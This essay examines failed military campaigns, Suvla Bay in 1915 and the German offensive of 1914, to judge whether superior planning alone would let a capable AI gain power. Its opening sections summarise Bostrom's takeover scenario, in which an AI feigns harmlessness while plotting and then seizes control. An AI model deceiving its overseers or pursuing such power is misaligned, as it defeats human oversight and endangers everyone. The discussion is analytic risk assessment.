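# Military campaigns that failed in execution despite sound strategic design, and what they predict about AI plans for gaining power

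## Military plans, their execution and the question about AI

A military campaign can fail because its plan was wrong or because the people carrying it out could not do what it required. Historians and defeated generals have often blamed famous failures on bad execution of a good plan. In August 1914 the German army advanced through Belgium to beat France within weeks, but by mid-September it was retreating from the Marne. In 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet Union and came close to Moscow before its offensive stalled. In September 1944 Allied airborne troops landed to seize a chain of bridges in the Netherlands, but the ground column never reached the paratroopers at the last bridge, in Arnhem. In April 1980 an American force on its way to free hostages in Tehran abandoned the mission at a landing site in the Iranian desert because it had too few working helicopters. In February 2022 Russian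 columns advanced on Kyiv but withdrew within six weeks.

A very capable AI might make better plans than any human staff. These campaigns offer some evidence about whether better plans would bring it power, because they show what went wrong when human staffs with large armies tried to carry out their own.

Strategic design means the aim, main effort and sequence that planners choose before a campaign begins. Execution means everything people do to carry out the design, including supply, movement, orders, reports and corrections.

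### Strategy, operations, tactics and logistics

Armies divide the planning and conduct of war into three levels. In *Levels of War*, an older U.S. Army course text, the strategic level concerns national security and the use of military forces to attain national objectives. The operational level concerns the campaigns that large formations plan and conduct, and the tactical level covers the techniques that win battles and engagements. For example, a government makes a strategic choice when it decides to defeat France before Russia, a staff works at the operational level when it routes several armies through Belgium, and a captain uses tactics to take a village. Strategic design, as defined above, includes the strategic level and much of the operational level.

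The levels of warfare depend on one another. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) defines an operation as a sequence of tactical actions with a common purpose. It warns that tactical operations become disconnected and unfocused actions without the context that the higher levels provide. The higher levels also depend on the tactical level, because the results of fighting keep their objectives realistic.

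The U.S. Army's *Operations Change the Army’s Approach to Sustainment* describes the levels of war as conceptual, with no finite limits or boundaries. The essay *Pick a Level Any Level* accepts that the levels fairly describe activities at different scales, but argues that a war has one outcome and that talk of levels lets the losing side treat the parts that went well as separate from the defeat. A general who says that the strategy was right and the troops or the supply services failed to carry it out may be doing this. He may also be telling the truth, because a single outcome can have several causes that a historian can tell apart.

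Military logistics is the work of obtaining, moving and maintaining materiel, facilities and people. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Logistics* (2023), it both enables and limits operations, and so determines what a force can achieve at each of the three levels. Early in the American Revolutionary War, for example, a shortage of wagons and poor roads limited the size, staying power and mobility of George Washington's army. Logistics can fail in planning, when planners ask for more than any transport service could carry, or in execution, when a transport service doesn't deliver what it had the means to carry.

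### Friction and the reach of a plan

*On War*, by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, contains the standard account of why execution is hard. In Book One, chapter 7 of the work, published in 1832 after his death, he describes friction, the build-up of many small difficulties that makes simple things hard. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover two more stages before night, with fresh horses on a good road. At the last station but one, the traveller finds no horses, or bad ones, and then meets hills, poor roads and darkness. Each obstacle is unremarkable, but after all of them the traveller is glad to arrive at all.

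Clausewitz compared an army to a machine but noted that friction in a machine acts at a few points, which an engineer can find, while every man in an army adds friction of his own. Even the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay, and danger and exhaustion make this worse. Chance can also disrupt any part of a plan. Fog stops a report from reaching the general, or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and the battalion arrives too late. A commander with an iron will can overcome such obstacles, but he wears out his army in the process.

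Clausewitz held that nobody can learn friction from theory, and compared the theorist to a swimming teacher who teaches the strokes on dry land. He also held that a good general must know about friction so as not to expect precision that it makes impossible. These views are reasonably consistent, because a planner can know that some battalion will need eight hours for its march, and leave room for the delay, without knowing which battalion it will be.

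Helmuth von Moltke the elder, who led the Prussian general staff in the wars of the 1860s and in 1870–71, wrote in an 1871 essay that no plan of operations "extends with any certainty" beyond the first contact with the enemy's main force (in the translation given by the quotation site WIST). The saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy is a broader version of his claim. He reasoned that a victory or defeat changes the situation so much that no human can see past the first battle, so new strategic decisions have to start from its result. His claim is about how far ahead a plan can reach, and it leaves a planner plenty to do before the first battle and after it.

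Moltke was wary of improvising for its own sake. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) quotes his warning that it is always serious to abandon a settled and well-devised plan for an unprepared one without pressing need. In Lythgoe's reading, Moltke saw planning and fighting as a cycle in which the plan brings the armies to battle under good conditions, the battle creates a new situation, and the next plan starts from that situation.

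### Mission command

If an order no longer fits the situation by the time it arrives, the officer on the spot has to be able to act without it. This is the reasoning behind mission command (*Auftragstaktik* in German), the practice of giving subordinates the aim and leaving the method to them. In a passage that Small Wars Journal reproduces, Adolf von Schell, a German captain on exchange at the U.S. Army's infantry school in the 1930s, told his hosts that a commander receives a mission and "how it shall be carried out is his problem." Von Schell said that only the commander on the ground can judge the conditions there and respond when they change.

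Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* traces the practice to an 1858 order in which Prussia's prince regent told his generals to oppose premature interference by superiors. Officers argued over it for decades. Some feared that attacks would lose their mass and firepower if every junior leader decided for himself. The 1888 field manual nevertheless committed the army to the new approach, and German officers came to consider hesitation worse than a wrong decision.

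The German army did not always live up to the idea, and Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age of mission command. Stahel relies on the historian Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels. Radio and the habit of leading from the front let senior officers direct their subordinates closely. One training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. The divisions were mostly defending, so the finding may not hold for an advance. Sigg found too much independence at the higher levels, where ambitious generals used their freedom to pursue their own operations, sometimes against the intent of their orders. The historian Jonathan Boff, in *Don’t Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, is also sceptical, at least about every level of command above the lowest.

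Giving subordinates freedom carries a risk even when they use it in good faith, because units that each respond sensibly to local conditions can stop working together. Lythgoe gives the example of the Israeli army, whose brigades fought almost independently in the Suez war of 1956, failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. The army won, but lost more lives than it needed to. Before the war of 1967 it tightened coordination between brigades and divisions, with far better results.

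Lythgoe also attributes the success of the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940 partly to planning and coordination from above, though many officers cite it as a triumph of initiative. General Heinz Guderian's corps had rehearsed the crossing before the campaign and worked from detailed orders. Two of its three divisions then stalled, while the commander of the third pushed on without orders. His initiative created an opportunity but left his men exposed. They escaped a severe defeat because Guderian hurried tanks across the river, and the tanks reached a key ridge just before the French did.

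### Kinds of failure

In a failure of insight, the planners were wrong about something that decided the outcome, such as the enemy's strength. In a failure of execution, the plan could have worked with the resources available, but timing, supply, communication or coordination broke down. To see the difference, suppose a baker agrees to provide breakfast for a conference of two hundred people.

- **Failure of insight.** The baker assumes that the guests will arrive hungry, but their hotel has already fed them. Nothing the baker does well that morning will help.
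- **Timing failure.** An action comes too late or too early for the conditions it depended on. The rolls arrive at half past nine, when the guests have gone into the lecture hall.
- **Supply failure.** In war, this means that fuel, ammunition, food or fodder does not reach the troops in the amounts they need. For the baker, half the flour never comes, and there are rolls for only a hundred.
- **Communication failure.** Orders or reports do not arrive, arrive late, or reach someone who misreads them. The organisers move the breakfast to another building and leave a message on a telephone that nobody checks.
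- **Coordination failure.** Units that depend on one another do not act together, even where the messages got through. The baker and the coffee firm both know the place and the hour, and both turn up, but each has counted on the other to bring the tables.

Friction can produce any of the four failures of execution, and one failure easily leads to another. A baker who spends the early morning hunting for flour, for example, will also be late. It can also be hard to tell a failure of insight from a failure of execution. If the mill had warned weeks before that it could deliver only half the flour, the shortage was a fault in the plan, even though it looked like a supply failure on the day. Sorting real campaigns therefore depends above all on a counterfactual test of whether the plan would have worked if it had been executed better with the means then available.

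### The question about AI

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the later argument about whether an AI could take control of the world. Its central concept on this question is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), lists the six abilities that Bostrom thought most important for an AI with that aim: strategizing (achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition), improving its own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom counts any of these as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

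In the takeover scenario that Grace summarises, the AI first improves itself until it has all of these abilities. It then prepares in secret, working out a robust long-term plan while pretending to be harmless, and finally acts in the open. Military history seems to offer a warning about this last step, execution. If excellent plans often fail for lack of fuel, working radios or units that arrive together, then superior planning alone may not bring power. Bostrom's definition of strategizing includes success against opposition, but leaves open whether better thinking would be enough to produce that success. Such an AI would also have more than its plans to rely on, since it could use the other five abilities to get money, machines and human helpers.

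The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubts the link between intelligence and power more generally. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis replies that brain size had grown much more before humans appeared, without any such effect. A superintelligent machine might compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse, much more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful. Even an AI that fell short of a decisive strategic advantage could do immense harm, for example through a failed bid for power that destroyed both human civilisation and the AI itself.

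There is no record of AI bids for world power, so people look for the closest human cases. Military campaigns are an attractive comparison because they pit a plan against opponents who are trying to defeat it, involve thousands of people and machines, and often leave behind both the written plan and a record of what happened. The discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) quickly turned to such cases. One commenter cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, in which a few hundred men twice overthrew large empires. Others answered that much of the Spanish success was due to disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find local allies too. Another exchange was about whether the United States could have dominated the world in the first years of the atomic bomb, when no other country had it. A sceptic objected that the Soviet Union had lost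 much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42 and recovered.

Some military writers doubt that the past is a good guide to how an AI's plans would fare. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, points out that human minds conceived every existing theory of war, and that an advanced AI might form quite different ones. He also attributes the absence of any lasting world government to the limits of human intelligence. On that view, a more intelligent planner could succeed where every conqueror has failed. Clausewitz's account of friction suggests instead that much of the difficulty comes from war itself and would slow even a brilliant planner.

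The famous campaigns can help decide between these views only if their plans were sound, and historians dispute that. A sound plan wrecked by friction counts against the idea that planning brings power, while a poor plan shows that human staffs can plan badly and that a better planner might have noticed the fault. The best-known example is the Schlieffen Plan, which Schlieffen devised as chief of the German general staff. GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents, describes it as a proposal to defeat France swiftly with a scythe-like sweep through Belgium and Holland, while a much smaller force held off the Russians. Much of the plan's reputation comes from what German officers wrote after they had lost the war. Mombauer, in *Moltke and the origins of the First World War*, describes a "Schlieffen school" of military commentators who deliberately promoted a favourable view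 of Schlieffen and distorted the role of his successor, the younger Moltke. She regards Wilhelm Groener, who had served on the general staff under both men, as the school's creator.

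## How to tell a bad plan from a good plan badly carried out

After a defeat, the losing general tends to defend the plan, while people who know the result tend to say it never had a chance. In *On War* (Book Two, chapter 5), Clausewitz discusses how to judge a commander fairly. He divides the work, which later translators call critical analysis, into three tasks: finding out what happened, tracing effects back to their causes, and asking whether the means suited the end. The last task takes some imagination, because Clausewitz thought it unfair to condemn a choice without naming a better one the commander could have made.

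Clausewitz gives an example of a choice that everyone had admired. In July 1796 Napoleon gave up the siege of Mantua to attack the Austrian columns coming to relieve the town. He won brilliantly, but he lost his siege guns, and a town that would soon have fallen held out for another six months. Clausewitz suggests that Napoleon could have stayed where he was, with 40,000 excellent infantry behind earthworks against 50,000 Austrians. Armies had often done this successfully in the time of Louis XIV. He thinks critics missed the option only because it had gone out of fashion.

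### A procedure in five steps

A historian can apply this approach to a whole campaign in five steps:

1. Fix which plan to judge, at what date and for what aim.
2. List what had to be true for the plan to work.
3. Mark each condition as known to be false, knowable, or open at the time.
4. Apply the counterfactual test, changing only the execution.
5. Estimate the margin, meaning how much could have gone wrong before the plan failed.

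Fixing the aim matters because the same move can look wise or foolish depending on what it was for. Clausewitz judges Napoleon's 1797 advance from northern Italy over the Alps against the Archduke Charles differently at three levels. The advance worked as a way to force back Charles's weaker army before its reinforcements came. From the French government's position it was extremely hazardous, because the government knew that its armies on the Rhine could not move for six weeks, and the Austrians could have used that time to bring troops from the Rhine and crush Napoleon. On a still wider view, Austria had no reserves in front of Vienna, and a threat to the capital might bring peace.

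The list of conditions replaces the vague claim that a plan was good with several claims that someone can check. A condition was knowable if the planners could have found out whether it held with the time and methods they had, for example by sending a scout or asking the railway staff. Otherwise it was open, as the enemy's reaction usually is.

In the counterfactual test, the historian keeps the army's resources fixed and changes only how people moved, reported and supplied one another. The historian can assume that the army marched on time and read its messages correctly, but not that it had extra trucks or better guns.

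The margin for error matters because friction ensures that something will go wrong. A plan that works only if everything goes right is poor, even if each part of it is possible. Slack (spare time, troops, transport or routes) widens the margin.

These steps lead to one of three verdicts. The plan was unsound if it depended on an assumption that the planners knew, or could have found out, was false, or if it left almost no margin for error. It was sound but badly executed if the same army, with the same means, would probably have succeeded by doing its work better. It was a reasonable gamble that failed if it depended on something uncertain, the odds justified the stakes, and events went against the planners.

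Napoleon's march to Moscow in 1812 shows how hard it can be to recognise a reasonable gamble. The plan depended on whether losing Moscow would make Tsar Alexander agree to peace. Alexander had made peace after the battle of Friedland in 1807, and the Austrian emperor had done so in 1805 and 1809. In 1812 Alexander held out, and by Clausewitz's reasoning no improvement in the march or the retreat could have made up for that. Clausewitz thinks it natural to say that Napoleon read his opponents correctly in the earlier wars and wrongly in 1812, though he admits that we know this only from the results. He refuses to conclude that the earlier campaigns were reckless too, and he doesn't blame the defeat on freak bad luck, because nobody could call Alexander's firmness unpredictable.

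### Failures to learn, anticipate and adapt

Clausewitz wrote mostly about the choices of one commander. In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), Eliot Cohen and John Gooch look instead at how whole organisations fail, and identify three basic kinds of failure. The U.S. Navy failed to learn in 1942, when it was slow to adopt convoys against German submarines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Anatomy of the Long War's Failings* (2009) notes that the navy could have drawn on British experience from the First World War and from 1940–41. Israel failed to anticipate the attack that Egypt and Syria launched in 1973. The British failed to adapt at Gallipoli in 1915, where they did not use an opportunity that chance and enemy weakness had given them.

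Failures can also combine. Cohen and Gooch attribute the defeat of the U.S. Eighth Army in Korea in late 1950 to failures to learn and to anticipate, and the fall of France in 1940 to all three kinds of failure. Robert Doughty, a U.S. Army officer and historian of the 1940 campaign, objected in a review that Cohen and Gooch treat the combined failures no differently from the basic ones.

Failures to learn or anticipate often lead to failures of insight, because they leave false assumptions in the plan before the campaign begins. A failure to adapt happens during the campaign, so it is a failure of execution. But a failure to learn can also cause a failure of execution. For example, an army that has learned nothing about water supply may have a good plan and still run out of water.

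Cohen and Gooch analyse a defeat by drawing up a matrix of command levels and critical tasks. They enter what went wrong at each level on each task, then trace the "pathways" by which one failure caused or worsened another. This guards against blaming whoever was nearest to the disaster.

### Suvla Bay, August 1915

In April 1915 the Allies landed some 70,000 troops on the Gallipoli peninsula in Turkey to help the Royal Navy get through the Dardanelles to Constantinople, but the Turks confined them to a few footholds near the shore. In August the Allied commander, Sir Ian Hamilton, tried again. In the main attack, troops would set out from Anzac, the Australian and New Zealand position, and climb the heights of Sari Bair. A fresh corps under Sir Frederick Stopford would land at Suvla Bay, a few miles to the north.

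The landing began just before dawn on 7 August and surprised the Turks. Stopford put about 20,000 men ashore that day against no more than 2,000 defenders with eleven guns, according to Cohen and Gooch's chapter on the battle, which the website Weapons and Warfare reproduces. The Turkish reinforcements were 30 miles away. For 48 hours very little stood between the British and the hills, but the British spent most of that time near the beach. An artillery officer saw infantrymen sitting about or bathing. Stopford stayed on his ship. Hamilton arrived late on 8 August and ordered a brigade to take the heights of Tekke Tepe that night, but it needed most of the night to assemble. When it attacked in the morning, Turkish troops under Mustafa Kemal, later known as Atatürk, seized the heights first and drove it back.

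Cohen and Gooch concluded that the highest authorities in London had no direct part in this failure. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, had refused Hamilton the corps commanders he wanted, but Hamilton then had to make up for it. Below London, the main problems in their account fall into a matrix like this one:

| Level | Aim and orders | Preparation | Water and communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | Put the harbour ahead of the hills and left Stopford to himself | Withheld maps until the afternoon before the landing | Did not settle who was responsible for water; stayed on an island an hour away |
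| Stopford | Passed on orders with less urgency | Expected trenches that did not exist | Left water to others until it reached the beach; stayed on his ship |
| Division and brigade commanders | Misunderstood the purpose of the landing and quarrelled over orders | In one brigade, learned of their task at the last minute | Made no proper search for wells; left telephones behind |
| Troops | Stopped and waited for orders | Had no experience of such landings; many went 52 hours without sleep | Queued for hours for water; some cut the hoses on the beach |

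One pathway, down the second column, starts with Hamilton's emphasis on the harbour, which encouraged a pessimistic general to be more cautious. Staffs at each level then weakened the orders further, until they omitted some of the key hills. Inexperienced soldiers without a clear objective stopped. Cohen and Gooch conclude that although the men at the front do fail, the more important failures happen in the rear. An Australian Army Research Centre study of the whole campaign also puts most of the blame on the organisation of command and staff work.

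The first of the five steps, choosing the plan to judge, is difficult here. On 22 July Hamilton made capturing the bay Stopford's main objective. Stopford was to take the low hills behind it quickly and then the heights to the north and east, and Hamilton hoped Stopford could afterwards help the attack on Sari Bair. A week later, after Stopford complained that he had too few howitzers, Hamilton revised the orders to put securing a supply base first, even if that took the whole corps. By the revised orders, the landing was hardly a disaster, since the British did take the bay. People who call Suvla the great lost chance of the campaign are judging it by a larger aim, and Cohen and Gooch find no sign that Hamilton had planned for it. A fair test between these two, based on the orders of 22 July, is whether the corps could have taken the heights around the bay before Turkish reinforcements arrived.

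For the landing at Suvla to succeed, it had to surprise the Turks, the men needed water, the brigadiers had to understand that speed mattered, and the Turks had to react slowly. Hamilton could not know beforehand whether he would achieve surprise or how fast the Turks would react, and he was lucky with both for two days. He could have known most of the rest. Aerial photographs showed that the few Turks in the area held weak positions, but Hamilton's staff did not point this out to Stopford. Hamilton knew that the maps were misleading and that the troops were new to battle. He also had good reason to suspect that Stopford was not up to the job, but had chosen him because he needed someone senior enough to command one of the divisional generals, who guarded his rank jealously.

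Several well-known explanations of the defeat fail the counterfactual test because they depend on extra resources. The poet John Masefield, who served at Gallipoli, thought that "two fresh battalions and a ton of water" would have been enough. A general who was there wished for more trench mortars. Hamilton thought that an Indian division, or one with experience in France, would have walked onto the hills at once.

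But the British could have done much more with what they had. General William Birdwood had started work on the water supply for the April landing at Anzac nearly two months ahead. He bought 2,000 kerosene tins and some donkeys to carry them, and had engineers look for water as soon as the troops landed. Within 48 hours they had sunk twenty wells, which gave 2,000 gallons a day. Nobody asked for his advice about Suvla, where there were wells too. The commanders also made poor use of their communications. Engineers had run a cable from Stopford's ship to the shore and telephone lines forward from there, and Hamilton had promised Stopford three wireless stations in his instructions. Yet when two brigadiers disagreed about whether they had orders to attack, one of them had to walk back through the sand to ask, because neither had brought his telephone.

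If Stopford had gone ashore, ordered his brigades to advance on the hills and sent parties to look for water, he would probably have taken the hills by 8 August. Cohen and Gooch consider 48 hours ample time. It is much harder to say whether the Allies would then have won the campaign, because that depended on the main attack at Sari Bair, on Turkish reserves further away and on what the government in Constantinople did next. Clausewitz warned that the further a critic follows the effects of one cause, the more other causes he has to take into account.

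The British had far more men and time at Suvla than they needed. Winston Churchill, who had done more than anyone to bring about the campaign, wrote at first that the slightest change in the sequence of events would have brought success. The historian Alan Moorehead had nearly the opposite impression, that each event led inexorably to the next. Cohen and Gooch warn that people are especially likely to believe that a failure to adapt was a near miss. The British could have absorbed several mistakes at Suvla, but they made so many, at so many levels, that correcting any single one might not have been enough. They may even have had more than the 48 hours. Hamilton wrote in his diary for 11 August, which the Gallipoli Association's *11 August 1915* reproduces, that as far as his airmen could see, a high ridge near the bay was still unoccupied.

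So the landing plan was workable, but its commanders carried it out badly. Hamilton did weaken the plan by giving the harbour priority over the hills. The plan for the Gallipoli campaign as a whole was worse. By Cohen and Gooch's account, the campaign began without a clear operational design and with less than half the troops Kitchener had first thought necessary. It also rested on the belief that any British soldiers must be better than Turkish ones.

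### Can a plan be sound if its army cannot carry it out?

Hamilton's plan needed speed, but he gave it to inexperienced troops under a passive general. On one view, that alone makes it a bad plan. In *The Execution Trap* (2010), Roger Martin, then a business school dean, makes the general argument about companies and rejects any distinction between strategy and execution. As an example of the popular view, he quotes the banker Jamie Dimon, who said in 2002 that he would rather have first-rate execution and a second-rate strategy than a brilliant idea and mediocre management.

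Martin objects that this way of thinking treats senior managers as a brain that chooses and everyone else as arms and legs that obey, when in fact people make choices at every level of a company. He compares strategy to a white-water river, in which choices run down from the source to the mouth. Later, in *It is Logically Indefensible AND Bad for You* (2022), he wrote that a strategic choice that nobody acts on is by definition a bad one. Richard Rumelt, another writer on business strategy, also counts coherent action as part of a good strategy.

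Suvla fits this picture quite well. One of the brigadiers chose to dig in instead of supporting an attack, and his choice mattered more that day than most of what Hamilton had written. Martin's argument also exposes a danger in the counterfactual test. If the historian may imagine any improvement in execution, almost every plan will pass. An army's known weaknesses are part of its means, like its trucks, so the historian has to leave them in place and assume only what those troops and commanders could reasonably have done. Birdwood's preparations are useful evidence here because they show what a British general had managed on the same peninsula a few months before. His Anzacs had more initiative than Stopford's men, but Cohen and Gooch argue that firm direction from above could have made up for much of the difference.

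Martin's definition goes too far, though. If a plan is bad whenever people fail to carry it out, then calling a failed plan bad only repeats that it failed. Suppose one commander's plan needs every column to arrive within the same hour, while another's, with the same army and the same aim, leaves two days to spare. Both may fail, but the second plan was still better because its wider margin gave it better odds, and any sensible officer would have chosen it beforehand. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes Ward Edwards as saying that a decision is a bet and that its quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome."

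### How the result distorts the judgement

Anyone who studies a famous defeat already knows how it ended, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. Clausewitz thought a critic should ignore whatever the commander could not have known, above all the result, but that nobody could do this completely.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether people judge an outcome to have been more likely once they are told it happened. He gave students a short account of the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, a war they did not know about, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students received no outcome. Others read a final sentence that presented one of the four as what had really happened, and for most of them this sentence was false. Students without an outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34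 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 per cent.

Fischhoff ran six such experiments, with two historical events and two psychiatric cases. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by an average of 11 percentage points. Their belief about the outcome also affected which facts they thought were important. Students who thought the British had won found it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, much more so than students who thought the Gurkhas had won. In further experiments, people also overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome. In military history, this hindsight bias makes the warnings that a staff ignored look much clearer than they were at the time.

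FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the work, lists one success and two failures, so the size of the bias is less certain than its fame suggests. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), found a fairly large effect with 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025) was one of the failures.

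Outcome bias is a separate mistake, in which people think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when they know the odds. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students a list of medical decisions. In one, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 per cent of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions 0.7 points higher when the outcome was good. Seven of the eight students asked said that the result should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

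The same thing happened with plain gambles. When a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300, people rated his thinking at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. This effect has held up better than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. The gap in ratings between success and failure was roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original.

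Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is some reason to suspect a bad decision when we do not know what the decision maker knew. Military historians are often in that position, because much of what a commander knew was never written down. They should give the outcome less weight when the records are better.

Both biases make failed plans look worse than they were. Defeated generals have an interest in making their plans look better, and German generals' accounts after both world wars are the best-known examples. The commanders at Suvla disagreed about the water supply. Stopford claimed that thirst had reduced men to drinking their own urine, while Hamilton held that water had not been a problem and blamed inexperienced troops. Each version suited the man who gave it, since Stopford regarded Hamilton's headquarters and the navy as responsible for getting water to the beach. But in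 his own despatch on the campaign, Hamilton listed the lack of water among the difficulties of operating at Suvla.

Papers written before the battle are safer evidence. On 26 July, twelve days before the landing, Stopford wrote to Hamilton that nobody could expect troops to attack organised trenches without a large number of howitzers. On 31 July he wrote that he would probably be unable to help Birdwood. So before any of his men had gone thirsty, he was already explaining why they might not get very far.

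## The German offensive of 1914

On 2 August 1914, the first day of mobilisation, Helmuth von Moltke the younger, chief of the general staff since 1906, called Germany's army commanders to Berlin to go over their orders. The deployment order, which the online chronology *Timeline* reproduces, sent most of the army through Belgium and Luxembourg into France. The line would pivot at Metz and Thionville, and the right wing, on the outside of the turn, would set the pace.

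Seven armies stood side by side, numbered from north to south. Alexander von Kluck's First Army was on the outside of the wheel, so it had the longest march, with Karl von Bülow's Second Army next to it. The Sixth and Seventh Armies guarded the southern end, in Alsace-Lorraine. The right wing set off on 18 August, won a string of battles near the frontier and reached the Marne, east of Paris, in the first days of September. There the French and British counter-attacked, and on 9 September the German right began to retreat.

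To test the Schlieffen school's claim that Moltke threw away a winning plan, one must first settle which plan its members meant.

### Two plans under one name

Schlieffen set out his idea in a memorandum dated December 1905, just before he retired. Zuber reports in *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011* that Schlieffen wrote it in January and February 1906. Schlieffen put seven-eighths of the army on the right, between Metz and Aachen, and left one-eighth to guard Lorraine. The right wing would sweep through Belgium and northern France, pass west of Paris and push the French army back towards Switzerland. In Stein's version (*Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, 2021), the Germans would destroy the French army south-west of Paris about forty days after mobilisation and then turn on Russia.

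Moltke kept the basic idea but changed a good deal. He assigned eight new divisions to the defence of Alsace-Lorraine and strengthened the fortifications of East Prussia. He also stayed out of the Netherlands, so that a blockaded Germany could go on trading through Dutch ports. According to Stein, some historians now call the result the Moltke plan. The table compares the two, with corps figures from the historian Terence Holmes. (A corps normally had two divisions.)

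| | Schlieffen's memorandum | Moltke's campaign of 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies | France, with Britain in a supplement | France, Britain, Belgium and Russia |
| Force in the west | 48½ corps, some of which did not exist | 34 corps |
| Route of the right wing | Belgium and the Netherlands, then west of Paris | Belgium, then east of Paris |
| Force for a final battle on the line from Verdun to Paris | 33½ corps | 22 corps |

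Moltke's orders of August 1914 are the plan to judge, because the army tried to carry them out. His aim was ambitious; in May 1914 he had spoken of defeating the French within six weeks of the start of operations.

### The argument over the plan

In the 1920s, three officers led the case against Moltke, who had died in 1916 and could not reply. Hermann von Kuhl had been chief of staff of First Army during the campaign, Wilhelm Groener had run the army's railways, and Wolfgang Foerster worked on the official history. They held that Schlieffen's memorandum was close to infallible and that Moltke, who had only needed to carry it out, had instead strengthened the left wing at the expense of the right. Groener also accused him of being too soft to control his army commanders, as *The Auftragstaktik Problem* recounts.

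These officers had privileged access to the evidence. According to Zuber, the Reichsarchiv, the Potsdam archive that held the pre-war plans, showed them to almost no one except reliable retired officers. British bombs destroyed most of the files in April 1945. The officers were right that the German right wing was too weak when it reached the Marne. But the eight divisions that Moltke put in Lorraine were new and had not been created at the right wing's expense, so at most he missed a chance to strengthen it.

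Gerhard Ritter found Schlieffen's drafts among captured papers in the United States and published them in 1956. They showed that the plan, supposedly certain to succeed, called for divisions Germany did not have. Schlieffen wrote six drafts before he was satisfied, and they also showed how much trouble he had finding any way to win. Ritter considered the plan inflexible and very risky, a gamble "whose success depended on many lucky accidents," as quoted by Clare, a history-teaching website.

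Terence Zuber, a retired American infantry officer, went much further in 1999 and argued that the memorandum had never been a war plan. It required 96 divisions, when Germany had 72 in 1906 and sent only 68 to the western front in 1914. It also dealt with a war against France alone and left East Prussia open, although German intelligence in 1906 still expected Russia to field about 25 divisions there. In Schlieffen's exercises, he usually let the enemy attack first, moved troops by rail and counter-attacked close to the German border. Zuber concludes that the memorandum was an argument for a bigger army. He also cites a map that Moltke's staff drew in 1911 to time the march, which shows the right wing reaching the Somme on the 31st day of mobilisation. Zuber guesses that going round Paris would have taken at least another twenty days, which would have made the famous forty-day victory impossible.

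Four historians replied in print. Holmes agreed that the memorandum concerned a war against France alone, but took it seriously as a plan for one. He read the march round Paris as what the Germans would have to do if the French fell back to a continuous line between Paris and Verdun. Robert Foley explained why Schlieffen could have intended the plan seriously. Japan had just beaten Russia, which was also in the middle of a revolution, so for a few years a short war in the west looked possible. Annika Mombauer addressed what the dispute meant for Germany's responsibility for the war. Gerhard Gross used newly discovered sources in *There Was a Schlieffen Plan* (2008).

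Many historians rejected Zuber's thesis, as Stein notes, though previously unknown documents emerged during the quarrel. Hew Strachan, who published Zuber's first article on it to start a debate, has largely accepted the thesis. Zuber seems most convincing about the missing divisions and least convincing in concluding that no plan existed. A general can write a paper both to describe a campaign and to ask for the troops it needs. Moltke's deployment order also follows the outline of the memorandum fairly closely.

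Zuber and Holmes disagreed in print for a decade, but their dispute matters less for judging 1914 than its length suggests, because both hold that the army Moltke sent west was far too small for the manoeuvre in the memorandum. Holmes puts it at 70 per cent of the minimum. If the French refused a decisive battle and withdrew behind the Marne, Moltke had no force to get round them. Schlieffen had foreseen this withdrawal, so the planners could have checked before the war whether the army was large enough to respond to it.

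### From Liège to the Marne

The marching went remarkably well. Davie traced the route of Kluck's First Army day by day in *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914*. The army covered the 155 km from Liège through Brussels to Mons in seven days, and another 165 km in the next seven, fighting as it went. It then slowed to about 18 km a day and reached the Marne on 5 September. The standard in German regulations was 22 km a day, and First Army came close to that for three weeks. Schlieffen's timetable required it to pass Brussels by 23 August, but on that day it was already fighting the British at Mons, some 50 km further on. By the time it neared Paris, it was roughly five days ahead of the timetable, though about 150 km too far east.

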